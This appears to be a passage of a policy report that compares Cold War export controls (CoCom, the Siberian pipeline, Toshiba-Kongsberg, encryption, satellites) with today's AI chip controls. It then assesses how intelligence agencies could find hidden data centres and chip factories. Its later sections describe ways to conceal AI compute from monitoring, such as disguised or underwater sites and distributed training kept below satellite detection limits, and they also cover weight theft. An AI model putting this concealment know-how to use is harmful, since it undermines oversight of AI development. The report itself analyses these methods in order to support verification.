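CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which contained items with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines and computers. They agreed not to sell the most sensitive of these without CoCom's permission. They could sell some others up to a quota. They had to report sales of the rest and watch how buyers used them.

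A company that wanted to sell a restricted item applied to its own government, which took the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. Any member could block the request. Each government then enforced the decision through its own laws and customs officers, because CoCom had no power to punish anyone.

CoCom members approved nearly every request to export controlled goods. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The United States was also the largest applicant, mainly because American companies led in computers. Other members thought it hypocritical to object to their exports while seeking so many exceptions of its own, and some suspected that slow American reviews were meant to hold up competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment thought Washington's cumbersome licensing system was a more likely cause of the delays.

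### American aid and the early embargo

Congress tried to use foreign aid to enforce the embargo. The Battle Act of 1951 required the president to cut off aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc, unless he found that the cutoff would harm American security. The threat looked formidable because American aid to Western Europe came to $6.3 billion in 1949, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Trade did not exceed aid until 1955.

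The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, then shrank to 170 by August 1954 and 118 by July 1958. These changes roughly track the decline in aid, but they also track the Korean War, which lasted from June 1950 to July 1953.

No president ever cut off aid under the act. Allies did sell some embargoed goods, and presidents used the security exception to avoid punishing them, so the absence of cutoffs doesn't show that the threat worked. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno attributes allied cooperation more to the war than to the threat of losing aid. Allied governments accepted a broad embargo while they feared a Soviet attack, and pressed for a narrower one as soon as the fear eased. Aid probably made agreement easier, but the list still shrank once the allies wanted it shorter.

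### What CoCom did to Soviet technology

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review), conclude that CoCom probably slowed the Soviet Union but was not the main reason it stayed behind. They draw on declassified intelligence and earlier histories to compare the technology Soviet agencies obtained with the use Soviet industry made of it.

Soviet agencies obtained a great deal of Western technology. The KGB set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire it, and by the early 1980s the unit had about a thousand officers doing this around the world. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology that the Soviet Union had obtained. Companies based in the United States and West Germany helped build the Soviet Union's most advanced chip factory.

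Estimates of the resulting delay vary widely. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work, wrote in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years. The Pentagon later used documents from a KGB source code-named Farewell to calculate that theft and illegal purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to between 4 and 6 a decade later. These figures are hard to reconcile because both cover the late 1970s. The Pentagon also wanted stricter controls, so it had an interest in showing that controls mattered and that they were being evaded. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno treat as authoritative, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

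Soviet industry made poor use of the Western technology it obtained. Factory managers were rewarded for meeting output quotas, and installing an unfamiliar machine put the quota at risk. Engineers often copied Western designs, so they finished after the West had moved on. In the late 1960s, for example, Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers. By the time the copies reached users in the early 1970s, IBM had announced the next generation.

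These two explanations are harder to separate than the study suggests. A company that buys a machine legally usually gets training, spare parts and repairs with it, while a smuggler often gets none of these. The embargo may therefore have caused some of the Soviet failure to absorb technology. Historians have no Cold War without CoCom to compare against, so Hanson's "probably" seems about as strong a conclusion as the evidence allows.

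### The Siberian pipeline

In 1962 the United States persuaded NATO to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. West Germany, which depended most on American protection, made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed. Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

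Twenty years later the Reagan administration tried again with stronger legal powers. When Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the administration responded by banning sales of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. It reportedly gave the Europeans five hours' warning (Nephew, *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*, 2019). The ban threatened a 3,000-mile pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe.

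American officials feared that the Soviet Union would use the gas to blackmail NATO members. By one estimate, Soviet gas would supply about 30 percent of the gas used in West Germany, France, Italy and Spain. European governments pointed out that it would provide only 5 to 6 percent of Western Europe's total energy, and they wanted to buy less oil from the Middle East. They also disagreed with Washington about Poland. In January 1982 their foreign ministers condemned Soviet pressure on the country but did not hold Moscow directly responsible, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank.

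The United States appeared to hold a chokepoint over the Soviet gas pipeline. The pipeline's compressors needed rotors that General Electric had patented, and among its European licensees only the French company Alsthom could make them, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). In June 1982 Reagan extended the export ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies producing under American licences. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) explains that he wanted to stop Alsthom from supplying the rotors that General Electric could no longer ship.

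European governments refused to cooperate. In early August, Britain told its companies to honour their Soviet contracts (Nahaylo, 1982, *Russia's economic lifeline*). French, Italian and West German companies also went ahead. Some had little choice. One German contractor's parent company faced possible bankruptcy without its $265 million share of the work. The administration retaliated by denying the defiant firms American oil and gas technology, although some of its own lawyers doubted that it had the legal power to break European contracts, according to *The Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (2016).

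Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. In return, allied governments agreed to study their trade policies towards the Soviet Union and to sign no new gas contracts during the study, though France promptly denied being part of any deal. Soviet engineers finished the pipeline two years later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Russian Gas Pipeline Could Pose Danger to Europe*.

American negotiators had achieved more before June, when the wider ban was only a threat. They used the threat to win support for higher interest rates on loans to the Soviet Union, and the European Community cut imports of about 60 Soviet products, a reduction worth about $150 million a year. These gains were small, but imposing the ban led to open defiance.

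Washington had also been unwilling to bear much of the cost itself. Reagan had ended the embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981. In July 1982, a month after ordering European companies to break their contracts, he extended the grain agreement for another year. Riddle, a website on Russian affairs, argues that this reluctance destroyed American credibility and doomed the sanctions. It gave the Europeans an easy answer to American appeals, but it can't have been the only reason the sanctions failed, because the Europeans also wanted the gas.

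### Toshiba, Kongsberg and quieter submarines

American pressure worked much better five years later, in the case of two companies that had broken a rule their own governments had accepted. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union four milling machines in 1981 for $17.4 million. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once to shape smooth, quiet submarine propellers up to 30 feet across. CoCom banned tools with three or more axes, so Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that these had two. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and signed a five-year service agreement, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

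Four smaller machines followed in 1983. It is unclear how the Americans found out. By one account, a disgruntled employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to CoCom. By another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become harder to hear.

Japan reopened its investigation in April 1987 at American urging, and its police raided 14 sites linked to Toshiba Machine. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) give a detailed chronology of what followed. Japan banned the company from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, enlarged its export control staff and raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and announced a law that would also cover services and technical knowledge. The Japanese and American navies began joint research on tracking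 quieter submarines.

Members of Congress wanted to go further, and one smashed a Toshiba radio in public. The State Department opposed compulsory sanctions because they would discourage allied cooperation and invite retaliation. Congress imposed them anyway in 1988, after Japan had tightened its law. Japanese officials protested that policing their exports was their own responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The prospect of losing the American market had probably hastened Japan's reforms, so the threat of sanctions again seems to have achieved more than the sanctions themselves.

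The case also showed how porous CoCom was. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that Norwegian police found that, over ten years, French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls. Toshiba Machine had once turned down Soviet buyers, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. Members that obeyed the rules lost business to those that did not, which made further violations more tempting.

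Published estimates of the military damage run from $1 billion to $100 billion, far too wide a range to be of much use. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported that American officials argued Soviet submarines became quiet only after the Toshiba sale. But the Soviets also bought French machines, so it is hard to say which sale mattered most.

### Encryption and satellites after CoCom

CoCom disbanded in March 1994, and in 1996 its members joined Russia and other states in the much weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. Members keep a common list and exchange information about exports, but each government decides for itself what to sell, so a single member's objection can no longer block a French sale as it could under CoCom. Wassenaar's members also had no common enemy when they founded it.

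Encryption software, which scrambles data with a secret key, soon proved difficult to control because anyone could copy it. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. In the early 1990s the US government classed this software as a munition and generally allowed exports of mass-market programs only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for American intelligence agencies to search. The version of the Netscape browser sold in the United States used 128-bit keys.

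In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit encryption key in eight days using idle computers. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had already released a strong encryption program called PGP, which quickly spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

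In 1998 American negotiators persuaded the other Wassenaar members to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but each government still applied the rule in its own way. The next year researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies complained that the controls lost them sales without keeping the technology from anyone, and a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring licenses to export source code violated free speech. The Clinton administration dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

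The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary software for several years, which had some value for American intelligence. They also left a lasting weakness, because many websites kept supporting the old 40-bit and 56-bit systems, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit this.

Satellites are much harder to copy, but other countries could build them too. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American communications satellite crashed, and the satellite's maker helped investigate the failure. Members of Congress feared that this help had improved Chinese missiles. They passed a law that moved commercial satellites back to the munitions list in March 1999, which put them under State Department licensing. The rules covered even minor American components in a foreign satellite and effectively barred launches on Chinese rockets.

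The French manufacturer Alcatel responded by marketing a satellite that it said contained no controlled American parts, and China launched one in 2007. China was also developing its own large communications satellites and selling them to countries such as Nigeria and Venezuela. China still had access to communications satellites even though the United States had kept American ones off Chinese rockets.

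Lind and Mastanduno blame the restrictions for a fall in the American share of the world satellite market from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005. The cause is less certain than the fall itself. Demand collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000, and European manufacturers were merging and improving anyway. Customers ordered only about 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could noticeably change the American share. American companies probably lost some sales because of the rules, since foreign buyers complained about delays and Alcatel designed a product to avoid them, but nobody has convincingly separated these losses from those with other causes. Congress changed the law in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control the following year, though not for export to China.

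### What separated success from failure

Mastanduno's book distinguishes a strategic embargo, which covers goods of direct military value, from economic warfare, which covers anything that strengthens the other side's economy. CoCom's members generally supported a strategic embargo and resisted economic warfare. Mastanduno also argues that the United States had to set an example. In the 1970s it asked for more and more exceptions for its own companies, and its partners did the same.

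Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), which examines about a hundred sanctions cases, finds that allies are more likely to join when the leading country accepts significant costs itself. Accepting those costs shows that it is unlikely to abandon its partners after they give up their own trade. Martin also finds that international institutions help, because a country that breaks a joint decision puts other kinds of cooperation at risk.

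| Case | Few suppliers | Agreed threat | Narrow controls | Who bore most of the cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom during the Korean War | Yes | Yes | No | Allied exporters, offset by American aid | Broad embargo, soon cut back |
| Siberian pipeline | Yes, for the rotors | No | No | European companies | Defiance, then withdrawal |
| Toshiba and Kongsberg | Fairly few | Yes | Yes | The two companies | Stricter allied laws |
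| Encryption | No | Only in part | No | American software companies | Most restrictions dropped |
| Satellites | Fairly few | No | No | American manufacturers | European and Chinese substitutes |

Agreement on the threat seems to have mattered most, though five cases are too few to show how much any one condition contributed. The pipeline case shows that controlling a chokepoint was not enough by itself. American sacrifice was not enough either. Congress imposed the satellite rules without European agreement, so the business that American companies lost mostly helped their European competitors.

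### How advanced chips compare

The supply of advanced chips is at least as concentrated as that of any technology CoCom controlled, and nearly all the important suppliers are in the United States or friendly countries. Chips also favor the side imposing controls because a single smuggled chip adds almost nothing to a country's compute. Smugglers have to move hundreds of thousands of them, and keep doing so as new models appear, whereas a single stolen machine or blueprint could help the Soviet Union improve a whole class of weapon.

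The other conditions are weaker now. The Soviet army stood in the middle of Germany, while China poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands. South Korea and Taiwan are much closer to China, but both worry about provoking it. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Allies defied Washington in 1982 over a fairly minor trading partner, and they have far more reason to do so over China.

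The controls have also grown, as CoCom's did when American officials moved from restricting products to restricting the knowledge needed to make them. The Biden administration promised to restrict only a "small yard" of technologies but expanded it almost every year. By Martin's reasoning, the sales American companies have lost in China should help persuade allies. But the Trump administration gave allies reason to doubt that it would keep to the embargo itself when it let Nvidia sell H20 chips again in 2025, reportedly in exchange for Chinese minerals.

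Lind and Mastanduno think the largest difference between China and the Soviet Union is that Chinese companies can absorb the technology they obtain. China supplies 80 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and 80 percent of world solar cell exports, and they cite Huawei's 2023 phone and DeepSeek's 2025 model as evidence that chip controls may even speed up innovation. Their argument is persuasive for batteries and AI models but less so for chip manufacturing, where Huawei remains far behind. Chinese industry is much better than Soviet industry was at using foreign technology, but it has not yet replaced the equipment it can no longer buy.

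The Jamestown Foundation (2023), a Washington research institute, is among those calling for a new CoCom. It argues that unilateral controls are inadequate because China is deeply integrated into the world economy, so the United States should organise a successor with effective enforcement. A standing body could also make members act at the same time, which would have denied Chinese factories the months they used in 2023 to stockpile Dutch and Japanese machines. Lind and Mastanduno oppose the idea because it would force governments such as South Korea's to choose publicly between their main ally and their main customer. The history supports their caution about a formal treaty, since CoCom's members would not accept one even under a greater threat. It is weaker evidence against a quiet arrangement among the few governments that control the most important machines, with a short list of controlled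 goods and the power to veto one another's sales.

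## Intelligence: finding hidden chips, data centres and factories

American officials learned of Toshiba Machine's sales only years after its machines had reached the Soviet Union. Smuggled chips and secret data centres are similarly hard to detect today. US intelligence agencies have far more money than BIS to look for them. It is hard to judge how well they would do, since most of their work is secret and past searches for hidden weapons programmes had very mixed results.

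### What $109 billion pays for

Congress gave the National Intelligence Program $78.1 billion and the Military Intelligence Program $30.9 billion for fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors. Together they made up about 1.5 percent of federal spending.

The national programme pays for intelligence that serves policymakers or several departments, such as satellite imagery. It covers the whole budget of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the strategic work of agencies such as the National Security Agency. The military programme pays for intelligence that supports tactical operations. A search for a secret data centre would therefore fall mainly to the national programme. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that military money can expand national systems, so the two programmes are not strictly separate.

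The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reports in *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) that the administration has requested $81.9 billion for the national programme for 2027. The Department of War has requested $50.0 billion for the military programme, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. ExecutiveGov calculates that the military request is about 62 percent more than Congress provided for 2026. The government has not explained what the extra money would buy. It could pay for sensors that watch Chinese chip factories or for better maps of the Taiwan Strait.

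The law requires the administration to publish only the total for the national intelligence budget. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Report 119-51* says classification prevents even the committee from disclosing more. The published totals also leave out some spending, including certain drones whose main purpose isn't intelligence, according to UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion*. The public last saw a detailed breakdown in 2013, when the Washington Post published parts of a $52.6 billion budget request that Edward Snowden had leaked. About 13 percent of it was for stopping the spread of illicit weapons. Nobody outside the government can say whether there is an equivalent figure for chips and AI today, or what it is.

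American agencies also draw on intelligence from allies. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intercepted communications through the Five Eyes arrangement, which grew out of a British-American agreement of 1946. Some partners are useful partly because of their location. Many transatlantic cables come ashore in Britain, and Australia hosts Pine Gap, a ground station that controls American spy satellites over Asia. Countries outside the group may know more about chips, because the companies that receive the orders are based in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

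### What a hidden site gives away

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the fullest list of ways to find undeclared AI projects. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. The table shows how the main methods apply to three kinds of target.

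| Method | Large data centre | Chip factory | Small research team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light satellites | Big halls, substations, rows of generators, cooling towers | Very large clean-room buildings with gas and water plants | An ordinary office |
| Infrared satellites | Steady heat day and night | Steady heat, as in other heavy industry | Nothing unusual |
| Power-grid analysis | A large load that hardly varies | A large load that hardly varies | Nothing unusual |
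| Signals interception | Messages between operators, suppliers and users | Orders, repair requests, engineers' messages | Messages, code and links to rented computers |
| Human sources | Builders, technicians, guards | Thousands of staff and visiting service engineers | A few dozen people who know one another |
| Financial and customs records | Purchases of chips, transformers and cooling equipment | Purchases of lithography machines and spare parts | Salaries and cloud bills |

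Scher and Thiergart rate satellites, human sources and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year. The rating means that governments could start using these methods soon, not that they would find any particular site. They also warn that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

Satellite images work best on the largest sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that an analyst can identify data halls, substations, backup generators and the big circular fans of cooling towers in images at 50-centimetre resolution. Commercial providers sell such images from about $15 per square kilometre. A large building with trucks around its edges and little other equipment is probably a warehouse. The federation compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with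 the companies' announcements and found discrepancies at both. But satellite images don't show which chips a building contains or how many. In hot countries, operators sometimes put their substations indoors, where satellites can't photograph them.

Infrared sensors can show that a data centre is in use, because it stays at much the same temperature all day. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes the heat as particularly difficult to mask. Analysts still need other evidence, since bakeries and cold stores also give off heat at night. Stanford HAI similarly reported that analysts studying nuclear sites noticed more when they combined heat images with ordinary photographs and open-source research.

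The power demand is also large. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 130 megawatts (MW), which by their conversion is roughly what 120,000 American homes use. They estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. If that pace has held since they wrote in November 2024, new chips could now do the same work with about 50 MW. Some naval reactors produce more than 100 MW of electricity, so a government with a nuclear navy could run a cluster off the grid, though building the plant secretly would itself be a substantial project.

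Power-grid analysis requires utility records. A state that is hiding a data centre usually controls its own utilities, so a foreign agency would have to steal the records or recruit someone who can read them. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but the agency must get permission to fly them over the site or be willing to do so without it.

Human sources can report what a building is for, which a camera cannot. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), a CIA journal article, argues that AI will make human sources more important by flooding other channels with disinformation and weakening the security of electronic communications. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where officers will meet their agents. The United States has already lost many sources in China. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Chinese authorities had killed at least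 a dozen CIA informants between 2010 and 2012 and jailed others.

Financial and customs records are the best way to find chips in transit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes how traffickers in nuclear goods set up front companies and forge documents but still leave traces in trade and company registers. Chip smugglers use the same methods and leave similar traces. Indictments and investigative reporting revealed the smuggling that Epoch AI could document. Prosecutors and journalists find such cases after the chips have left, and officials do not always act even when warned early, as in the Megaspeed case.

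### Factories and research teams

Chip factories are the easiest of the three targets to find. ASML's most advanced lithography machines weigh well over 100 tonnes and need constant servicing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that nobody can build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips, and also think secretly building a whole supply chain would be very difficult.

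However, a factory's owner can be hidden even when the building is visible. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip companies' trade group, warned its members that Huawei was acquiring and building plants across China under other companies' names. Satellite images could show the plants, but BIS needed to know whom the machines inside were for. Equipment development is easier to hide than production. In December 2025 Reuters, citing people who knew about the project, reported that former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had helped build a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in a secure Shenzhen laboratory earlier that year. The prototype had not yet made working chips. It is unclear when American intelligence learned of the project.

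A research team leaves less evidence than chips, data centres or factories. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or chipmaking. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A similar clue today would be a group of well-known researchers who stop publishing and change jobs together. It would be weaker evidence than in 1942, because many AI companies already keep their best work secret for commercial reasons.

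### Where the physical signs run out

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their main evidence is an automatic satellite-image classifier by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, which identified every data centre above 10 MW in its test set and missed all four below that level.

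Cooling makes large clusters easier to spot than small ones. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of 2,000 square metres, where its cooling towers would stand out because only about 3 percent of moderately sized American commercial buildings have them. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and hotels. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container with nothing distinctive outside.

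Searching for smaller sites also means checking more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, and the US has at least 137 of them. The 10 MW limit is based on one open-source analysis with a small sample, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so their limit is probably lower, but nobody outside the agencies knows by how much.

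These figures assume that the owner makes no effort to hide. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares some ways to hide a data centre. An underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, and the repair ships would be conspicuous. A data centre in a mine is easier to maintain, and one disguised as an ordinary industrial building is easier still, because deliveries and staff attract no attention.

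Even a large data centre could plausibly be disguised as a factory. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. The company did not hide the project, and the gas turbines outside made the site easy to identify anyway. A government that wanted to hide a similar conversion would need a less visible source of power.

Another approach is to count chips and look for missing ones. Epoch AI's public map of large data centres covered only about 15 percent of delivered AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media, a technology news site. Sales records cover more. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, analysts can trace 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough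 upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is ten times the size of the clusters they worry about most.

### How several weak methods add up

Optimism about detection often rests on combining methods. Suppose an agency has five ways to find a hidden data centre, each with a 30 percent chance of success in a given year. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones. If the methods work independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83 percent. This is not far below the roughly 90 percent that international nuclear inspectors aim for in detecting significant diversions of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). After three years, only about 1 such site in 200 would remain hidden.

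But methods rarely fail independently. A security service careful enough to disguise a building will probably also vet its staff, pay through front companies and keep its messages off the internet. Suppose half of all secret sites are carelessly hidden, and each method has a 50 percent chance of finding them in a year. The other half are carefully hidden, and each method has a 10 percent chance. The average for each method is still 30 percent, but the combined chance is 97 percent for the carelessly hidden sites and 41 percent for the carefully hidden ones, which averages 69 percent. After three years about 1 site in 10 is still hidden, and nearly all of those belong to the most capable governments. If the five methods always succeeded or failed together, the combined chance would be only 30 percent.

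An 83 percent chance of finding a hidden site within a year is equivalent to about 45 percent over four months, which is how long xAI took to build its data centre in Memphis. An agency may well find a hidden site eventually, but by then its owner may have finished training a model.

False alarms are as much of a problem as missed sites. In an illustrative case, 20 of 10,000 possible sites are secretly AI data centres, and a test flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the ordinary sites. It flags 18 covert sites and 499 ordinary ones, so only 3.5 percent of its alarms are right. Analysts can then apply further tests of the same quality to the flagged sites.

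| Stage | Covert sites still flagged | Ordinary sites still flagged | Share of flagged sites that are covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| After two tests | 16 | 25 | 39% |
| After three tests | 15 | 1 | 92% |

Three tests turn a useless list of suspected sites into a good one, but they miss a quarter of the covert sites. Each test has to use different evidence, because a refrigerated warehouse that triggers the first test by giving off steady heat may also trigger a second one that looks for steady power use. Each extra test also takes satellite time, agents or an inspection that the host government has to allow. A list that is 39 percent right may be good enough for sending an inspector, but it is much too weak to justify sabotage.

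### How well this worked with secret weapons programmes

The best-known success is Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, four days after Iran had told international inspectors about it, apparently because it knew the secret was out. Enrichment there began more than two years later. American officials said they had watched the site for several years and waited until construction had gone far enough to show that the tunnels were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and not for something else.

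Israel supplied the decisive evidence in a similar case. American analysts had noticed a large building in the Syrian desert but didn't know what it was. Its builders had covered it so that it no longer looked like a nuclear reactor. In 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside, which showed a reactor of a North Korean type. The case suggests that an ally's agent can be more useful than better cameras.

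The Soviet biological weapons programme is a much less encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, called Biopreparat, to develop them. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. American officials grew suspicious in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. But they did not understand the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. A weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory from outside, just as an AI data centre looks much like any other data centre.

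Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies greatly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. When the bombing began, air planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than 20, of which they classed 16 as main facilities. The agencies failed partly because Iraq was enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a 1940s method that Western analysts thought nobody would still use. International inspectors had visited Iraq regularly before the war, but they checked the activities Iraq had declared. Analysts who look only for the newest chips in purpose-built halls could similarly miss older chips or chips housed in other buildings.

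Eleven years later the agencies made the opposite mistake. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them believed it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American inspectors searched the country after the 2003 invasion and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

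The Iraq failure shows why analysts should check where reports came from before counting them as separate evidence. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories rested on about a hundred reports from a single Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. Analysts also took Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes as evidence of centrifuges, although experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for rockets. The agencies had missed so much in 1991 that they had reason to fear missing something again, which made them more willing to accept weak evidence.

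Few scholars have studied the record systematically. In *Misestimation* (2014), Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compared American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes and found them uneven, with the progress of some programmes underestimated and that of others overestimated. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), Vipin Narang finds that states that relied mainly on secrecy usually failed, and that only South Africa got nuclear weapons this way. A Soviet satellite spotted its test site in 1977, but South Africa went on to build six bombs, and outsiders got no confirmation until its president announced them in 1993.

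The cases suggest that American agencies are fairly good at discovering that a government has a large weapons programme, and considerably worse at judging its size, progress and purpose. This conclusion is somewhat too favourable, because the list leaves out programmes that nobody discovered. Nuclear programmes also took a decade or more and needed special materials that leave chemical traces, which gave the agencies many chances to notice them. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, but it depends on chips from a handful of factories, which gives analysts a better starting point than they had in Iraq.

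### Progress without a building

Better software makes a hidden project harder to find because the project needs fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needed 100,000 chips would need only about 10,000 two years later, roughly the smallest number that satellites can reliably detect. The improvement itself may be a few lines of code that a small team worked out in an office. The most advanced models at any time will probably still need very large clusters, so satellites are more useful for watching the leading developers than for preventing others from gaining a particular dangerous ability.

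Stolen model weights would let a foreign government skip training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Because the owner still has the original, it may not notice the theft. According to American prosecutors, the Google engineer Linwei Ding began copying files about the company's AI computing systems in May 2022. The Cipher Brief reports that Google detected unauthorised uploads only in December 2023. Ding took trade secrets rather than weights, which may be harder to steal if companies guard them more closely. A thief also needs chips to run the model for many users, though a small cluster is enough for a few.

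Distillation leaves more evidence because the developer has to query the stronger model, often through its owner's servers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese companies had used to do this. It could see the activity in its own records without relying on espionage.

Distributed training is the most direct way to evade physical detection. Developers normally train a large model at one site, or a few, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. If the chips exchange results less often, the sites can be far apart. Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres, with 5,000 chips in each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is below the level that satellites reliably detect. Scher and Thiergart think even a 30 percent increase in cost would not deter a determined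 government.

Investigators would have to find several of these sites and then show that they were working together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* points out that the owner of a single site could deny doing anything forbidden. Its proposed treaty would therefore limit connections between unmonitored clusters to 25 gigabits per second, far slower than the links inside an AI data centre. Traffic between the sites could reveal them, but a government could hide it by using its own cables.

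For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could together trace 98.5 percent of existing chips by checking customer records and spotting large sites, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The estimate assumes that both governments cooperate, so American agencies working alone would find fewer. Even with cooperation, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips would remain untraced, enough to fill 60 sites with 5,000 chips each.

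## Military force: strikes, interdiction and deterrence

If American officials find a secret data centre and its owner refuses to close it, the United States can threaten, sabotage or bomb it. American forces can reach almost any building on earth. But attacks on technology programmes have mostly delayed rather than ended them. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has also used up many of the missiles that a larger conflict would need.

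### Reach, spending and missiles

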